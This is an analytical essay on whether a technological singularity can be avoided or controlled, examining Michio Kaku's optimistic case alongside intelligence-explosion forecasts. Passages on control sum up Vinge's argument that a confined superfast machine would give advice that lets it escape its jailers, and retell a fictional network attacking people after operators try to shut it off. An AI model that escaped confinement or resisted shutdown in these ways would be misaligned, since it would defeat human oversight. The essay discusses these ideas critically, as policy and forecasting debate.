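# Can a technological singularity be avoided or controlled? The optimists' case and the intelligence-explosion forecasts

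## What a singularity is and what it would mean to avoid or control one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to understand or control. In most accounts, this happens because people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can design better machines, and progress then depends on how fast the machines work. The result is usually superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms all people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one. Researchers disagree about whether one is near, how suddenly it would arrive, and whether anyone could prevent or direct its arrival.

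### How the word came into use

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of a singularity to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a sign of a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted that the curve of progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In one sentence, Ulam summarized a conversation with von Neumann about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Because this is a summary, the phrase may be Ulam's rather than von Neumann's.

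The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

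Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, first in a short 1983 piece and then at a NASA symposium in 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats this creation as the essence of the event and describes what would follow as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Later writers often credit him with coining the term, though he himself quoted Ulam's earlier use of it.

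The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which change comes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). He based his argument on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He granted that any single technology speeds up and then levels off in an S-curve, but argued that a steeper curve follows each one, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. According to Fisher and Severini, he placed the singularity in the mid-2040s and described it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

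The dates that Adams and Good gave have passed, and Vinge's window has about four years left. The missed dates are evidence against anyone's ability to predict when the event will happen, but weaker evidence against Good's mechanism, which doesn't specify a date.

### Three senses of the word

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) identifies three of them as the major groups: ever faster change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had drawn the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a modest and a strong claim for each sense.

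Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean ever faster technological change. On the modest version of this view, technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the coming decades. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters predict fairly precisely when a given machine will arrive.

The idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon comes from Vinge. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains the comparison with a black hole, whose event horizon is a boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. The modest version of the claim is that a world with minds smarter than ours will differ in kind from our own.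 The strong version holds that such a world is wholly unpredictable, since anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level.

The intelligence explosion is the sense of "singularity" that comes from I. J. Good. The modest claim is that minds able to design smarter minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size until physical limits stop the process.

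Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that prediction still works after smarter minds arrive, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress will continue at the same pace once those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. An objection to one sense may therefore not apply to the others. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, Kurzweil's dates would be in doubt, but Good's loop might still run on better software.

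The word "singularity" has lost much of its technical use because its meaning is so loose. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, reports that researchers in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend) now seldom use it. They more often use "takeoff", which means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

### Three claims inside one forecast

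Forecasts of a singularity usually combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that growth in machine ability will cause further growth, that ability will jump above its earlier trend, and that nobody will be able to stop it.

In recursive self-improvement, the process behind the claim about feedback, an AI system does the research that produces a better successor. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it requires only training a new model, while the production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Feedback can therefore exist but still be slow if it is limited by the time needed to build factories.

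The claim about a jump concerns the shape of the takeoff. In a discontinuous takeoff, ability leaps well above the earlier trend, so the trend gives little warning. In a gradual takeoff, ability follows a visible trend, which may be steep. To see how steep, suppose an index of AI ability stands at 100, and compare three possible histories over nine months.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
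|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, 10% a month | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 | 214 | 236 |
| Rising growth: 10%, 20%, 30% and so on | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 | 577 | 980 | 1,764 | 3,352 |
| Steady growth with a tenfold jump in month 6 | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 1,772 | 1,949 | 2,144 | 2,358 |

The rising rates of 10%, 20% and 30% come from an example by Toby Ord of Oxford University. The growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month, so anyone with the first three months of data could have extrapolated the rest. Yet the index multiplies by more than 33 in nine months and overtakes the history that contains a jump. In that other history, the first five months are identical to steady growth, so nobody could predict the jump from them. "Gradual" therefore describes how much warning the trend gives, but not how long people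 would have to respond. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom AISafety.info cites on this point, predicts a "slow takeoff" that is continuous throughout and eventually extremely fast.

A technological singularity does not require anything to become infinite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit, and critics sometimes dismiss the technological kind as physically absurd for that reason. This objection does not apply to most proponents. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), itself a sceptical paper, notes that many argue only for exponential growth, and Sandberg found few if any who thought infinite progress plausible.

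A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how computer speed could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose that computers take over the research that makes computers faster, and that their first doubling of speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the time for each round of improvement shrinking towards zero. He thinks this highly unlikely, because designing a chip or training a model always takes some minimum time. Given such a minimum, no improvement per round, however large, produces a mathematical singularity, though growth may still be faster than exponential for a while.

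Jumps in AI ability can also happen without feedback from self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks, according to AISafety.info, that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may cause large leaps before self-improvement gets going. An apparent leap may even be an illusion. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low start. People barely notice differences among machines far below them, so when machine ability quickly crosses the narrow range of human ability, the steady rise looks like a sudden surge.

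The claim that nobody could stop the process is about governments and companies, so growth curves cannot settle it. Vinge based it on rivalry. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Fisher and Severini contrast his view that the process is inevitable with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that such a future was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, but that neither condition was guaranteed. They add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to be first, which would make Vinge's claim partly self-fulfilling.

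### A conditional and a choice

"If research is automated, an explosion follows" and "we can choose not to automate research" can both be true, though they often appear as opposites in this debate. The first statement is a conditional about what automation would lead to, which leaves open whether automation happens. A physicist can be certain that two lumps of uranium will explode when someone brings them together, and a government can still keep them in separate buildings.

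In one paper, Ord works out how explosive the loop could become and lists ways to restrict it, including monitoring, limits on monthly gains in capability, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on certain approaches. An optimist who answers a forecast of explosion with "we would not let it happen" has not disputed that the loop would be explosive if allowed to run. A forecaster who shows that it would be explosive still needs Vinge's argument about rivalry, or something like it, to show that anyone must start it.

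### Avoid, delay, control, merge

Avoiding a singularity means that it never happens. One possible reason is that thinking machines are impractical to build. Vinge mentioned that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against their practicality, and he allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress in chips might level off before anything "woke up". People might also avoid a singularity by choice, but that is much harder because every developer able to build such a machine would have to refrain permanently.

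Delaying a singularity means making it happen later than it otherwise would. Even a short, temporary delay can be worthwhile, depending on what people do with the time. Ord worries that self-improving AI would speed up the growth of capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond. A pause helps to the extent that safety research and society catch up.

Controlling a singularity means keeping it under human direction. This can involve controlling the pace of development or the behavior of the finished machine. A government can control the pace by licensing the training of large models. A mechanism to shut off a machine that becomes dangerous is an attempt to control its behavior. Good saw the need for this second kind of control. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile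 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining such machines physically or by rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge thought this would fail. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later offer helpful advice that also enabled the prisoner to escape. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals. His case against physical confinement rests on an analogy rather than an experiment, and it assumes an enormous gap in speed between the machine and its keepers. If the gap opened gradually, the keepers would have some time to test their methods on less capable machines.

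Merging means that people become part of the change, through implants, closer links to computers or alterations to the brain. Vinge called this route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He saw it as another path to a singularity, not protection against one. Merging would place some people, or their altered successors, among the superior minds, but it would guarantee nothing for those who do not take part.

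### Four positions and where they part

The physicist Michio Kaku thinks a singularity is far off, would come gradually, and can be managed with safeguards, friendly design and human enhancement. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion argue that once machines do AI research, each generation will improve the next so quickly that people will have little time to react. Those who expect gradual progress argue that bottlenecks in chips, experiments and human approval will keep AI progress slow enough for societies to see it coming and adapt. Advocates of prevention argue that governments and companies can and should agree not to build superintelligence.

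They part on these questions:

- Does AI research done by machines speed itself up, or do bottlenecks hold it back?
- Would dangerous machines arrive gradually, with warning?
- Would a shut-off device, friendly design or merging keep people in control of machines more capable than themselves?
- Have societies held back a technology that offered its owners a large advantage?
- Do AI developers and governments slow down when they see danger?

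## Michio Kaku's case that thinking machines can be kept in hand

Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York and a co-founder of string field theory, has written several best-selling books about the future. In *Physics of the Future* (2011), he forecast how science would change daily life by 2100. He expects machines to reach human intelligence late this century and in small steps, which would give people time to take precautions before the machines become dangerous.

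Kaku is a physicist, so his forecasts about computing rely heavily on other people's expertise. He interviewed more than 300 scientists for the book, according to Leonard (2011), in *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*. He asked them to start from technologies that already existed at least as prototypes, and he reasoned that the laws of physics can guide a forecast because they will be the same in 2100. Neil Gershenfeld (2011) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in his review *Physics of the Future*, found this premise appealing but the result disappointing, and called it "a kind of future by committee". He complained that Kaku repeated the hopes of technology's advocates uncritically, and he wanted to see some calculations and some forecasting from data. Gershenfeld was writing about the whole book, but his complaint fits the AI forecast, because Kaku's date for human-level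 machines is a personal judgment, not derived from a model.

### Six reasons to expect a late arrival

"No one knows when robots may become as smart as humans," Kaku writes, but he puts the date near the end of the century and gives six reasons. The technology writer Lincoln Cannon quotes all six from the book and answers them in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* (2011). *Roadblocks to the Singularity?*, by a blogger with a master's thesis on machine learning, does the same. Both critics treat the reasons as roadblocks to a singularity. Kaku introduces them as reasons for his date, which is a weaker claim, because an obstacle that takes thirty years to overcome supports a late date even if it doesn't prevent a singularity.

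Kaku begins with Moore's law, which he expected to slow down, and perhaps stop, around 2020 to 2025. In a September 2010 interview with the website Big Think, he explained that as engineers shrink silicon transistors, the chips produce enough heat to melt, and electrons leak out because quantum mechanics leaves their position uncertain. Physicists were studying optical, quantum, DNA and protein computers as replacements, but none was ready.

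An end to Moore's law would greatly change forecasts that extend its curve. Kaku states the law as a doubling of computer power every 18 months. At that rate, power would grow about ten-million-fold between 2010 and 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity. If the doubling stopped in 2020, power would grow only about a hundredfold. *Roadblocks to the Singularity?* replies that engineers could keep improving performance by running more processors in parallel. It also expects supercomputers to reach 10^19 calculations per second, an upper estimate of the brain's computing power, just after 2020, and concludes that a slowdown would come too late to prevent human-level AI.

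Kaku's second reason is that speed is not intelligence. A computer that matched the brain's speed would still lack "the necessary software and programming to make everything work". Cannon pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as a sign that machines were already beating people at more than calculation. But Watson was built for one kind of task, so its victory was weak evidence of general intelligence. The blog reviewer granted Kaku's point but argued that a computer fast enough to simulate a whole brain would be as intelligent as that brain, even if nobody had invented better software. This works only if scientists understand the brain well enough to simulate it.

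The third reason concerns the central requirement of Good's intelligence explosion, that machines can design better machines. Kaku notes that von Neumann studied what a machine would need to copy itself, but never asked whether the copy could be smarter than the original. A robot could give its copy more memory and chips, but Kaku asks whether the copy would then be smarter, "or just faster".

The reviewer in *Roadblocks to the Singularity?* thought the answer was trivial, since programmers write checkers programs that beat them and a learning program improves on its earlier self whenever it trains. These examples show improvement at particular tasks, whereas Good's loop requires a machine that gets better at making improvements. The reviewer's better example, meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn, shows that such improvement is possible, but not that it can continue for many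 rounds.

Even a copy that was "just faster" could be hard to control. Chips operate in about a billionth of a second and neurons in about a thousandth, so the reviewer estimated that a simulated brain could eventually run a million times faster than a living one and do a year's thinking in about half a minute. The reviewer conceded that adding more simulated brains might bring diminishing returns, since twenty people don't always solve a problem twice as well as ten.

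Kaku made a stronger claim in an April 2011 interview with the news program Democracy Now!, where he listed science and leadership among the things machines cannot do. If machines could never do science, they could not take over AI research, and the self-improvement loop could never start. However, he was talking about jobs and the economy, and a permanent limit would contradict his forecast of human-level machines by about 2100.

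His fourth reason is that software may not improve as steadily as hardware. He argues that engineering often grows exponentially, but basic research advances by "punctuated equilibrium", with long quiet periods between breakthroughs such as Newton's and Einstein's. Cannon replied that a government report had found algorithms improving faster than Moore's law. The blog reviewer argued that the breakthroughs are steps on a larger exponential curve, because programmers build each generation of languages and tools on the one before.

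Irregular progress is also a problem for Kaku's own position. Unpredictable breakthroughs could come early as well as late, and a large one could raise machine ability suddenly, while Kaku's hopes for control depend on a gradual rise.

The fifth reason concerns reverse engineering the brain, or working out its design by taking it apart. Kaku thinks the project's cost and size will delay it until the middle of the century, and that scientists may then need many more decades to make sense of the data. He gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. By 1986, scientists had mapped its 302 nerve cells and roughly 6,000 chemical synapses, the junctions that carry signals between those cells. Decades later, scientists still could not use the map to explain how the worm functions.

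The blog reviewer agreed that a map is not enough, but thought the missing piece was a good model of the single neuron. Since the number of neuron types is finite, simulating the worm, and later a person, would then be a matter of scale. The reviewer expected this work to be finished by 2050. Cannon compared the project to mapping the human genome, which started slowly and finished fast. The disagreement is partly about money. According to the reviewer, Kaku admits elsewhere in the book that a well-funded project could move quickly, but doubts that investors will see enough benefit in it. The argument also applies only to machines modeled on the brain, since a program that learns from examples doesn't need a map of neurons.

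Finally, Kaku expects no "big bang" in which machines suddenly become conscious. He believes that consciousness comes in degrees and that machines will gain it slowly. The reviewer objected that this would not prevent a singularity, since every believer in the singularity the reviewer knew already agreed with it. They expected change to accelerate until people could not keep up, without any magic moment. Kaku's sixth reason therefore counts against a sudden takeoff but not against a continuous one that is very fast. It also concerns consciousness, and a machine might become far better at research without becoming more conscious.

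### The ladder and the monkey stage

In 2010 Kaku told Big Think that machines were as smart as insects. He expected them to become as smart as mice, then dogs and cats, and probably monkeys by the end of the century. He was less certain that they would be as smart as people by then, but called it "definitely conceivable" if engineers solved the technical problems.

Kaku thinks robots will become dangerous when they are as intelligent as monkeys, because monkeys "can formulate their own plans" and do not have to obey anyone. On this view, a machine is dangerous if it has goals of its own. An insect-like robot might malfunction and hurt someone, but it wouldn't scheme against its owner. The most reassuring part of Kaku's case is that monkeys are less intelligent than people, so safeguards could be tested on the first dangerous machines while people could still outwit them.

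Kaku later gave the ladder a theoretical basis. In *The Future of Humanity* (2018), he defines consciousness as using feedback loops to build a model of oneself in order to reach a goal. A thermostat has one loop, which measures temperature. A flower might have ten, for water, sunlight, the direction of gravity and so on. Kaku measures a creature's consciousness by counting its loops and sorting them by what they model.

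| Level | Examples | What the feedback loops model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thermostats, flowers | Simple conditions such as temperature and light |
| I | Reptiles, fruit flies, mosquitoes | Position in space |
| II | Social animals | Relations with others in the group |
| III | Humans | Time, and especially the future |

Self-awareness, in this theory, is the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that fits one's goal. In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from the book, Kaku puts the best machines at the bottom of level I. He believes robots will become dangerous when they become self-aware, because they could then set their own goals, notice that these differ from ours, and come into conflict with us. He thinks this may happen by the end of the century, though he adds that nobody knows.

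The theory fits poorly with the monkey stage. Kaku now says that animals live only in the present and that their apparent planning is largely instinct. A monkey would therefore lack the self-awareness that he treats as the turning point, and the first dangerous machine would resemble a person more than a monkey. People would have a much smaller advantage over such a machine, or none. Kaku does not seem to have chosen between the two versions. In an interview from the same year, which Creighton reported in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, he repeated that machines might become dangerous once they were as smart as monkeys.

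One of Kaku's own examples also shows that machines need not gain abilities in the same order as animals. He mentions robots that can barely cross an empty room and DeepMind's Go-playing program, which models the future only within its game. That program had part of a level III ability without the social abilities of level II. A machine that gains abilities out of order could be dangerous in one respect while still looking primitive in others, so its level would be a poor warning sign.

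### A chip, a friendly design and a merger

Kaku's best-known remedy is a chip that switches a machine off if it starts to have "murderous thoughts". He told Big Think that people should put one in each machine once machines are as smart as monkeys. He compared this to the Three Laws of the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm people. The chip would have to recognize a murderous thought, and Kaku did not explain in the interview how it would do so. He is aware that switching a machine off can also fail, at least in fiction, since he retells the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a military network attacks humanity after its operators try to turn it off.

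Friendly AI is designed from the start to want what is good for people. The aim is to prevent a machine from ever wanting to do harm, whereas the chip restrains one that already wants to. In *Physics of the Future*, Kaku supports the chip, but the outcome he considers most likely depends on friendly design. He expects robots to be free to cause havoc but to have no wish to, because their makers will have designed them to be benevolent.

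The third remedy is to join the machines. Kaku had already explored it in the BBC series *Visions of the Future* (2007), whose first episode was about artificial intelligence. The BBC's summary presents the right kind of intelligent machine and enhanced human intelligence as two choices open to people. The episode shows a patient named Diane, whose brain pacemaker made her "a whole new person", then turns to Kurzweil's ideas for chips that would improve memory, vision and thought. Diane's implant was medical treatment, so it is weak evidence that a chip could make a healthy person cleverer. In his 2011 book, Kaku also expects tiny brain sensors to let people control computers with their thoughts. Enhancement would protect people by keeping machines from getting far ahead of them, if human brains could be upgraded about as fast as computers.

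### Kaku's statements since 2017

In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX argued in public about whether AI was a benefit or a threat. Kaku wrote in his 2018 book that Zuckerberg is right in the short term, because AI will make goods cheaper and create new jobs, and that Musk is right in the long term, because self-aware robots could threaten people. He urged readers to consider the problem early, before settlers on Mars come to depend on robots for their survival.

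Kaku told Creighton that a takeover by robots was a hundred years away but that "automatic killing machines" were an immediate danger. He imagined a drone with permission to attack anything it recognized as human, and said it might keep firing after a short circuit. Such a drone would need no plans or self-awareness. We can use the ladder to estimate when machines might choose to turn against people, but it offers no protection from simple weapons built to kill.

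After OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular, Kaku argued that the public was worrying about the wrong thing. In an August 2023 interview with CNN, he described chatbots as "glorified tape recorders" that take snippets of human writing from the web and splice them together. In *AI fears overblown?*, Rothenberg reports Kaku's view that chatbots cannot tell true from false, so a person has to supply that judgment. Kaku still expected them to benefit society and raise productivity. The tape-recorder comparison is misleading, because a language model produces text piece by piece from patterns learned in training and can write sentences that appear nowhere on the web.

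Kaku was more excited about quantum computers, which use the states of particles such as electrons to process information. *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he compared their parallel processing with the brain's and predicted that they would bring the real revolution in computing. This prediction weakens the first of his six reasons. In 2010, he had named quantum computers among the possible successors to silicon, none of which was ready. If quantum computers succeed as he hopes, the end of Moore's law may do less to delay thinking machines.

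InformationWeek's *Michio Kaku* reports that Kaku wanted a fact checker for chatbots' output, perhaps built into hardware, and opposed government regulation. "We want the industry to be self-policing," he said.

Kaku does not seem to have made a new forecast in his more recent appearances. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of his official website announced a Fox News interview in December 2025 and described AI as "a double-edged sword, equal parts threat and opportunity", with ethical dilemmas that people must address. This is closer to his position in 2018 than to his dismissive tone in 2023, but the announcement gives no date for human-level machines. In May 2026, Kaku spoke for more than an hour and a half on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. The summary of the episode, *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), lists alien life, quantum computers that break bank codes and human immortality as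 the main topics.

### The argument step by step

Kaku has never claimed that a singularity is impossible. When Big Think asked whether he believed in one, he said "I don't know" and spoke of "vast uncertainties" in extending Moore's law. He mentioned a conference of leading AI researchers whose estimates ran from 20 years to 1,000 years, with some answering "never". Nor does he claim that advanced machines will be harmless or that anyone has tested his remedies. His argument is about what will probably happen and what people could do about it. It can be set out as follows:

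1. Human-level machines require faster computers, better software and probably a much deeper understanding of the brain.
2. Progress on each of these will be slow or irregular, so human-level machines will probably not arrive until near the end of the century.
3. Machines will approach that level gradually, and nobody has shown that they can speed up the climb by building smarter copies of themselves.
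4. Machines will not turn against people until they can form their own goals, at about the level of a monkey.
5. People will therefore see the danger coming, and will still be more intelligent than the machines when it arrives.
6. At that point, people can install shut-off devices, design machines to be benevolent and enhance themselves.
7. People will take these precautions in time, and the precautions will work.
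8. Therefore, people can probably keep thinking machines under control.

Kaku states most of these steps himself. The fifth follows from the third and fourth, and the seventh is an assumption he needs but does not defend in these interviews and excerpts.

Kaku's conclusion depends less on the late date than the six reasons might suggest. If human-level machines arrived in 2040 after improving slowly, people would have less time to prepare, but they would still get a warning and could act on it. A sudden jump would be worse for his case, even if it came in 2100, because machines could go from harmless to more capable than people before anyone had tested a shut-off chip on one as clever as a monkey. The extra decades would help only if people had used them to prepare for a danger they had not yet seen.

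The seventh step also depends more on people than on technology. A chip protects the public only if every manufacturer installs it, including those who could sell a more capable robot without one, and only if no owner removes it. For this, Kaku relies on the industry to police itself and on his broader hope that humanity is growing into a peaceful planetary civilization.

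## What Kaku assumes about institutions and culture

Kaku takes his idea of a planetary civilization from astronomy. In 1964, the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use, to guide the search for intelligent life in space. In Kaku's version of the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilization commands the energy of a planet, a Type II civilization that of a star, and a Type III civilization that of a galaxy. Humanity is still Type 0 because it gets most of its energy from oil and coal, which Kaku calls "dead plants".

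Kaku adds politics and culture to the scale. In 2011 he told Leonard that he sees the "birth pangs" of Type I whenever he opens a newspaper, and that the internet is the beginning of its telephone system. In *A heavenly home or oblivion?*, Kaku (2005) had already listed other signs: English was becoming the planet's common language, the European Union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) were the start of a planetary economy, and a universal youth culture was forming. An essay on his website, *The Physics of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, mentions rock music and Hollywood films, and in interviews he has added fashion and sport.

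He also sees an opposing trend. He wrote in 2005 that fundamentalists sense that the change threatens their beliefs, and that people still have the "savage instincts" seen in sectarianism and racism. People with these instincts may now get hold of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He has described terrorism as a reaction against the coming Type I society, and admitted that he doesn't know which trend will win. "It's not clear that we'll make it," he told a forum in New York, according to Live Science's *Experts*. He told Leonard he was "pretty optimistic", but he placed the greatest danger in the passage from Type 0 to Type I, when people can already destroy all life on the planet.

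By one estimate, the galaxy should contain 10,000 intelligent species, yet astronomers have found none, and Kaku wonders whether only a handful survived this transition. The estimate is little more than a guess, but his use of it shows that he doesn't take a peaceful outcome for granted.

Kaku's remedies for dangerous machines work only if the trend toward cooperation prevails, because hostile sects and rival states would buy robots without a shut-off chip.

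### The arithmetic of "about 100 years"

In 2005, Kaku wrote that humanity would reach Type I in about 100 years if its energy use grew by 1 to 2% a year. A formula by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who turned Kardashev's types into a continuous scale, makes it possible to check this:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Sagan put Type II at 10^26 watts and Type III at 10^36, and extended the pattern down to 10^16 for Type I (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *2060*, 2022). The world used 20.16 trillion watts in 2024 (Gurovich, *Kardashev's Conundrum*, 2026). The logarithm of that figure is about 13.3, so K is about 0.73.

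Each step of 0.1 in the score is a tenfold increase in power, so at 0.73 the world uses only about 0.2% of the power that Sagan required for Type I. Its use would have to grow 500-fold, which would take ln 500 / ln(1 + g) years at an annual growth rate g. Kaku usually sets the threshold even higher. He told Big Think that a Type I civilization would use all the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, about 1.74 × 10^17 watts.

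| Annual growth in energy use | Years to Sagan's Type I | Years to all the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 625 | 912 |
| 2% | 314 | 458 |
| 3% | 210 | 307 |
| 6.4% | 100 | 146 |
| 9.5% | 68 | 100 |

Kaku's estimate of a century doesn't follow from his growth rate. After 100 years of 2% growth, the world would use about seven times today's power, and K would be about 0.82. Reaching Sagan's level in a century would take more than 6% growth a year, about three times the average Gurovich measured for 1965 to 2024. The essay on Kaku's website cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's more plausible estimate of about 200 years, which would require annual growth of a little over 3%.

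Researchers who have modeled energy supplies also give later dates. Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues projected that humanity would reach Type I in 2371, and they considered even this somewhat optimistic, according to Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022). Their date implies average growth of about 1.8% a year from 2018. Jiang and Das's *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) gives an earlier date of about 2271, but its own table contradicts this. With nuclear power growing by 1.57% a year, the simulation reaches 10^16 watts around 2636 but a level twenty times higher in 2271, which is impossible if energy use is rising.

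Growth may also slow. Zhang and colleagues expect K to reach only 0.7474 in 2060, and think Type I may take millennia if energy technology and policy stay on their present course. Gurovich found that a straight line fits the record since 1965 as well as an exponential curve. If the world kept adding power at that line's constant rate, it would need about 41,000 years to reach Sagan's level.

By Kardashev's own definition, however, the transition is already over. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) points out that he described Type I as close to the level Earth had reached in 1964. He put that level at 4 × 10^12 watts, and the world now uses five times as much. Much of the Cold War came after 1964, so reaching that level of energy use evidently did not bring peace.

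The date at which civilization reaches Type I matters for the control of AI because Kaku expects dangerous machines around the end of this century. He estimates that civilization will reach Type I at roughly the same time, but under Sagan's formula and present growth rates, it would do so about two centuries later. Institutions might mature well before energy use reaches the required level, but then the energy forecast would no longer support Kaku's optimism. The writer Michael Shermer separates institutions from energy use more clearly with a political version of the scale, which places chiefdoms at 0.4, empires at 0.6 and democracies at 0.7. On this scale, a country could fall from 0.7 to 0.6 even after a century of building power stations.

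The essay on Kaku's website says that a Type I civilization would have "thousands of years" to solve its racial, national and sectarian conflicts, so even a civilization that advanced might still be divided. Safeguards on intelligent machines would have to work long before these conflicts were resolved.

### The caveman principle

Kaku's confidence also rests on his belief that human personality has barely changed in 100,000 years. He calls the consequence the caveman principle. Knopf Doubleday's *The Caveman in Your Cube*, an extract from his book *The Future of the Mind*, defines it as a preference for "high-touch" over "high-tech". People would rather see a musician live than buy the recording, and would rather visit the Taj Mahal than own a picture of it.

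Kaku uses the "Caveman Principle" to explain why some forecasts failed. Associations Now's *How the Future of Associations Rests on the "Caveman Principle"* (2013) reports his view that offices kept their paper because people, like hunters, want "proof of the kill". Cities didn't empty when telework became possible, because people like to meet face to face. On this view, human nature limits change. Inventors can offer almost anything, but people adopt what suits their old desires and ignore much of the rest.

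Kaku extends this to life after a singularity. When Big Think asked him what a day in that world would be like, he replied that people would have perfect, ageless bodies and control objects with their minds, but would still want to look good to their peers. He concluded that life was "not going to be that much different". This assumes people would still be in charge. If machines ran the economy or the government, human tastes might have little influence on what happened next.

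Telework is also no longer a good example of the principle. Americans now work about a quarter of their paid days at home, compared with about 7% in 2019, according to surveys by the economists José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. The old desire for company didn't change during the pandemic, but many people formed new habits and kept them. The principle is better at explaining why people still want to meet than at predicting how much they will use a technology.

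A more serious problem is that the same unchanged nature includes the savage instincts Kaku fears. A column in Astronomy (2015) draws the opposite lesson from his, arguing that people evolved to hold on to their tribe and its traditions when they feel threatened, which may scare off a lion but doesn't help with global warming. If human nature is fixed, it limits how far people will change their institutions as well as how far they will let technology change their lives.

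### Four assumptions about people

To get from these ideas to the safe control of machines, Kaku has to assume that:

1. People who can communicate with one another will come to share values.
2. Institutions will mature as fast as machines do.
3. Manufacturers will install safeguards without being forced to.
4. Every country able to build dangerous machines will take part.

Shared communication makes agreement easier, but people can also use it to organize against one another. The two sides in the American Civil War had a common language and, until the fighting began, a common telegraph network. Kaku regards the internet as the telephone system of a tolerant planet, but Islamic State used it to recruit fighters from dozens of countries.

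The sociologist William Ogburn challenged the assumption about institutions in *Social Change* (1922), where he argued that the parts of a culture change at different speeds. Inventions usually come before the laws and customs that govern their use, and people suffer in the meantime. He called this delay "cultural lag". His main example was factory accidents. Machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but courts went on applying rules from an age of hand tools, which often left injured workers to bear the cost. States did not begin to pass effective compensation laws until around 1910.

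Ogburn's example also counts against the assumption about manufacturers. Factory owners could have fenced off dangerous machinery in 1870, but many did so only when the law made injuries expensive for them. Kaku's shut-off chip would create the same problem, since the owner would pay for it while much of the benefit went to strangers. Voluntary pledges by AI companies are also subject to this problem, because they are easiest to keep when they cost little.

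Kaku himself acknowledged the lag when he told a conference covered by Associations Now that "the information explosion is not a wisdom explosion." He expected wisdom to become a prized commodity and thought people would gain it by debating different points of view. But he gave no reason to think they would gain it as quickly as engineers improve machines.

### Kaku's signs since 2010

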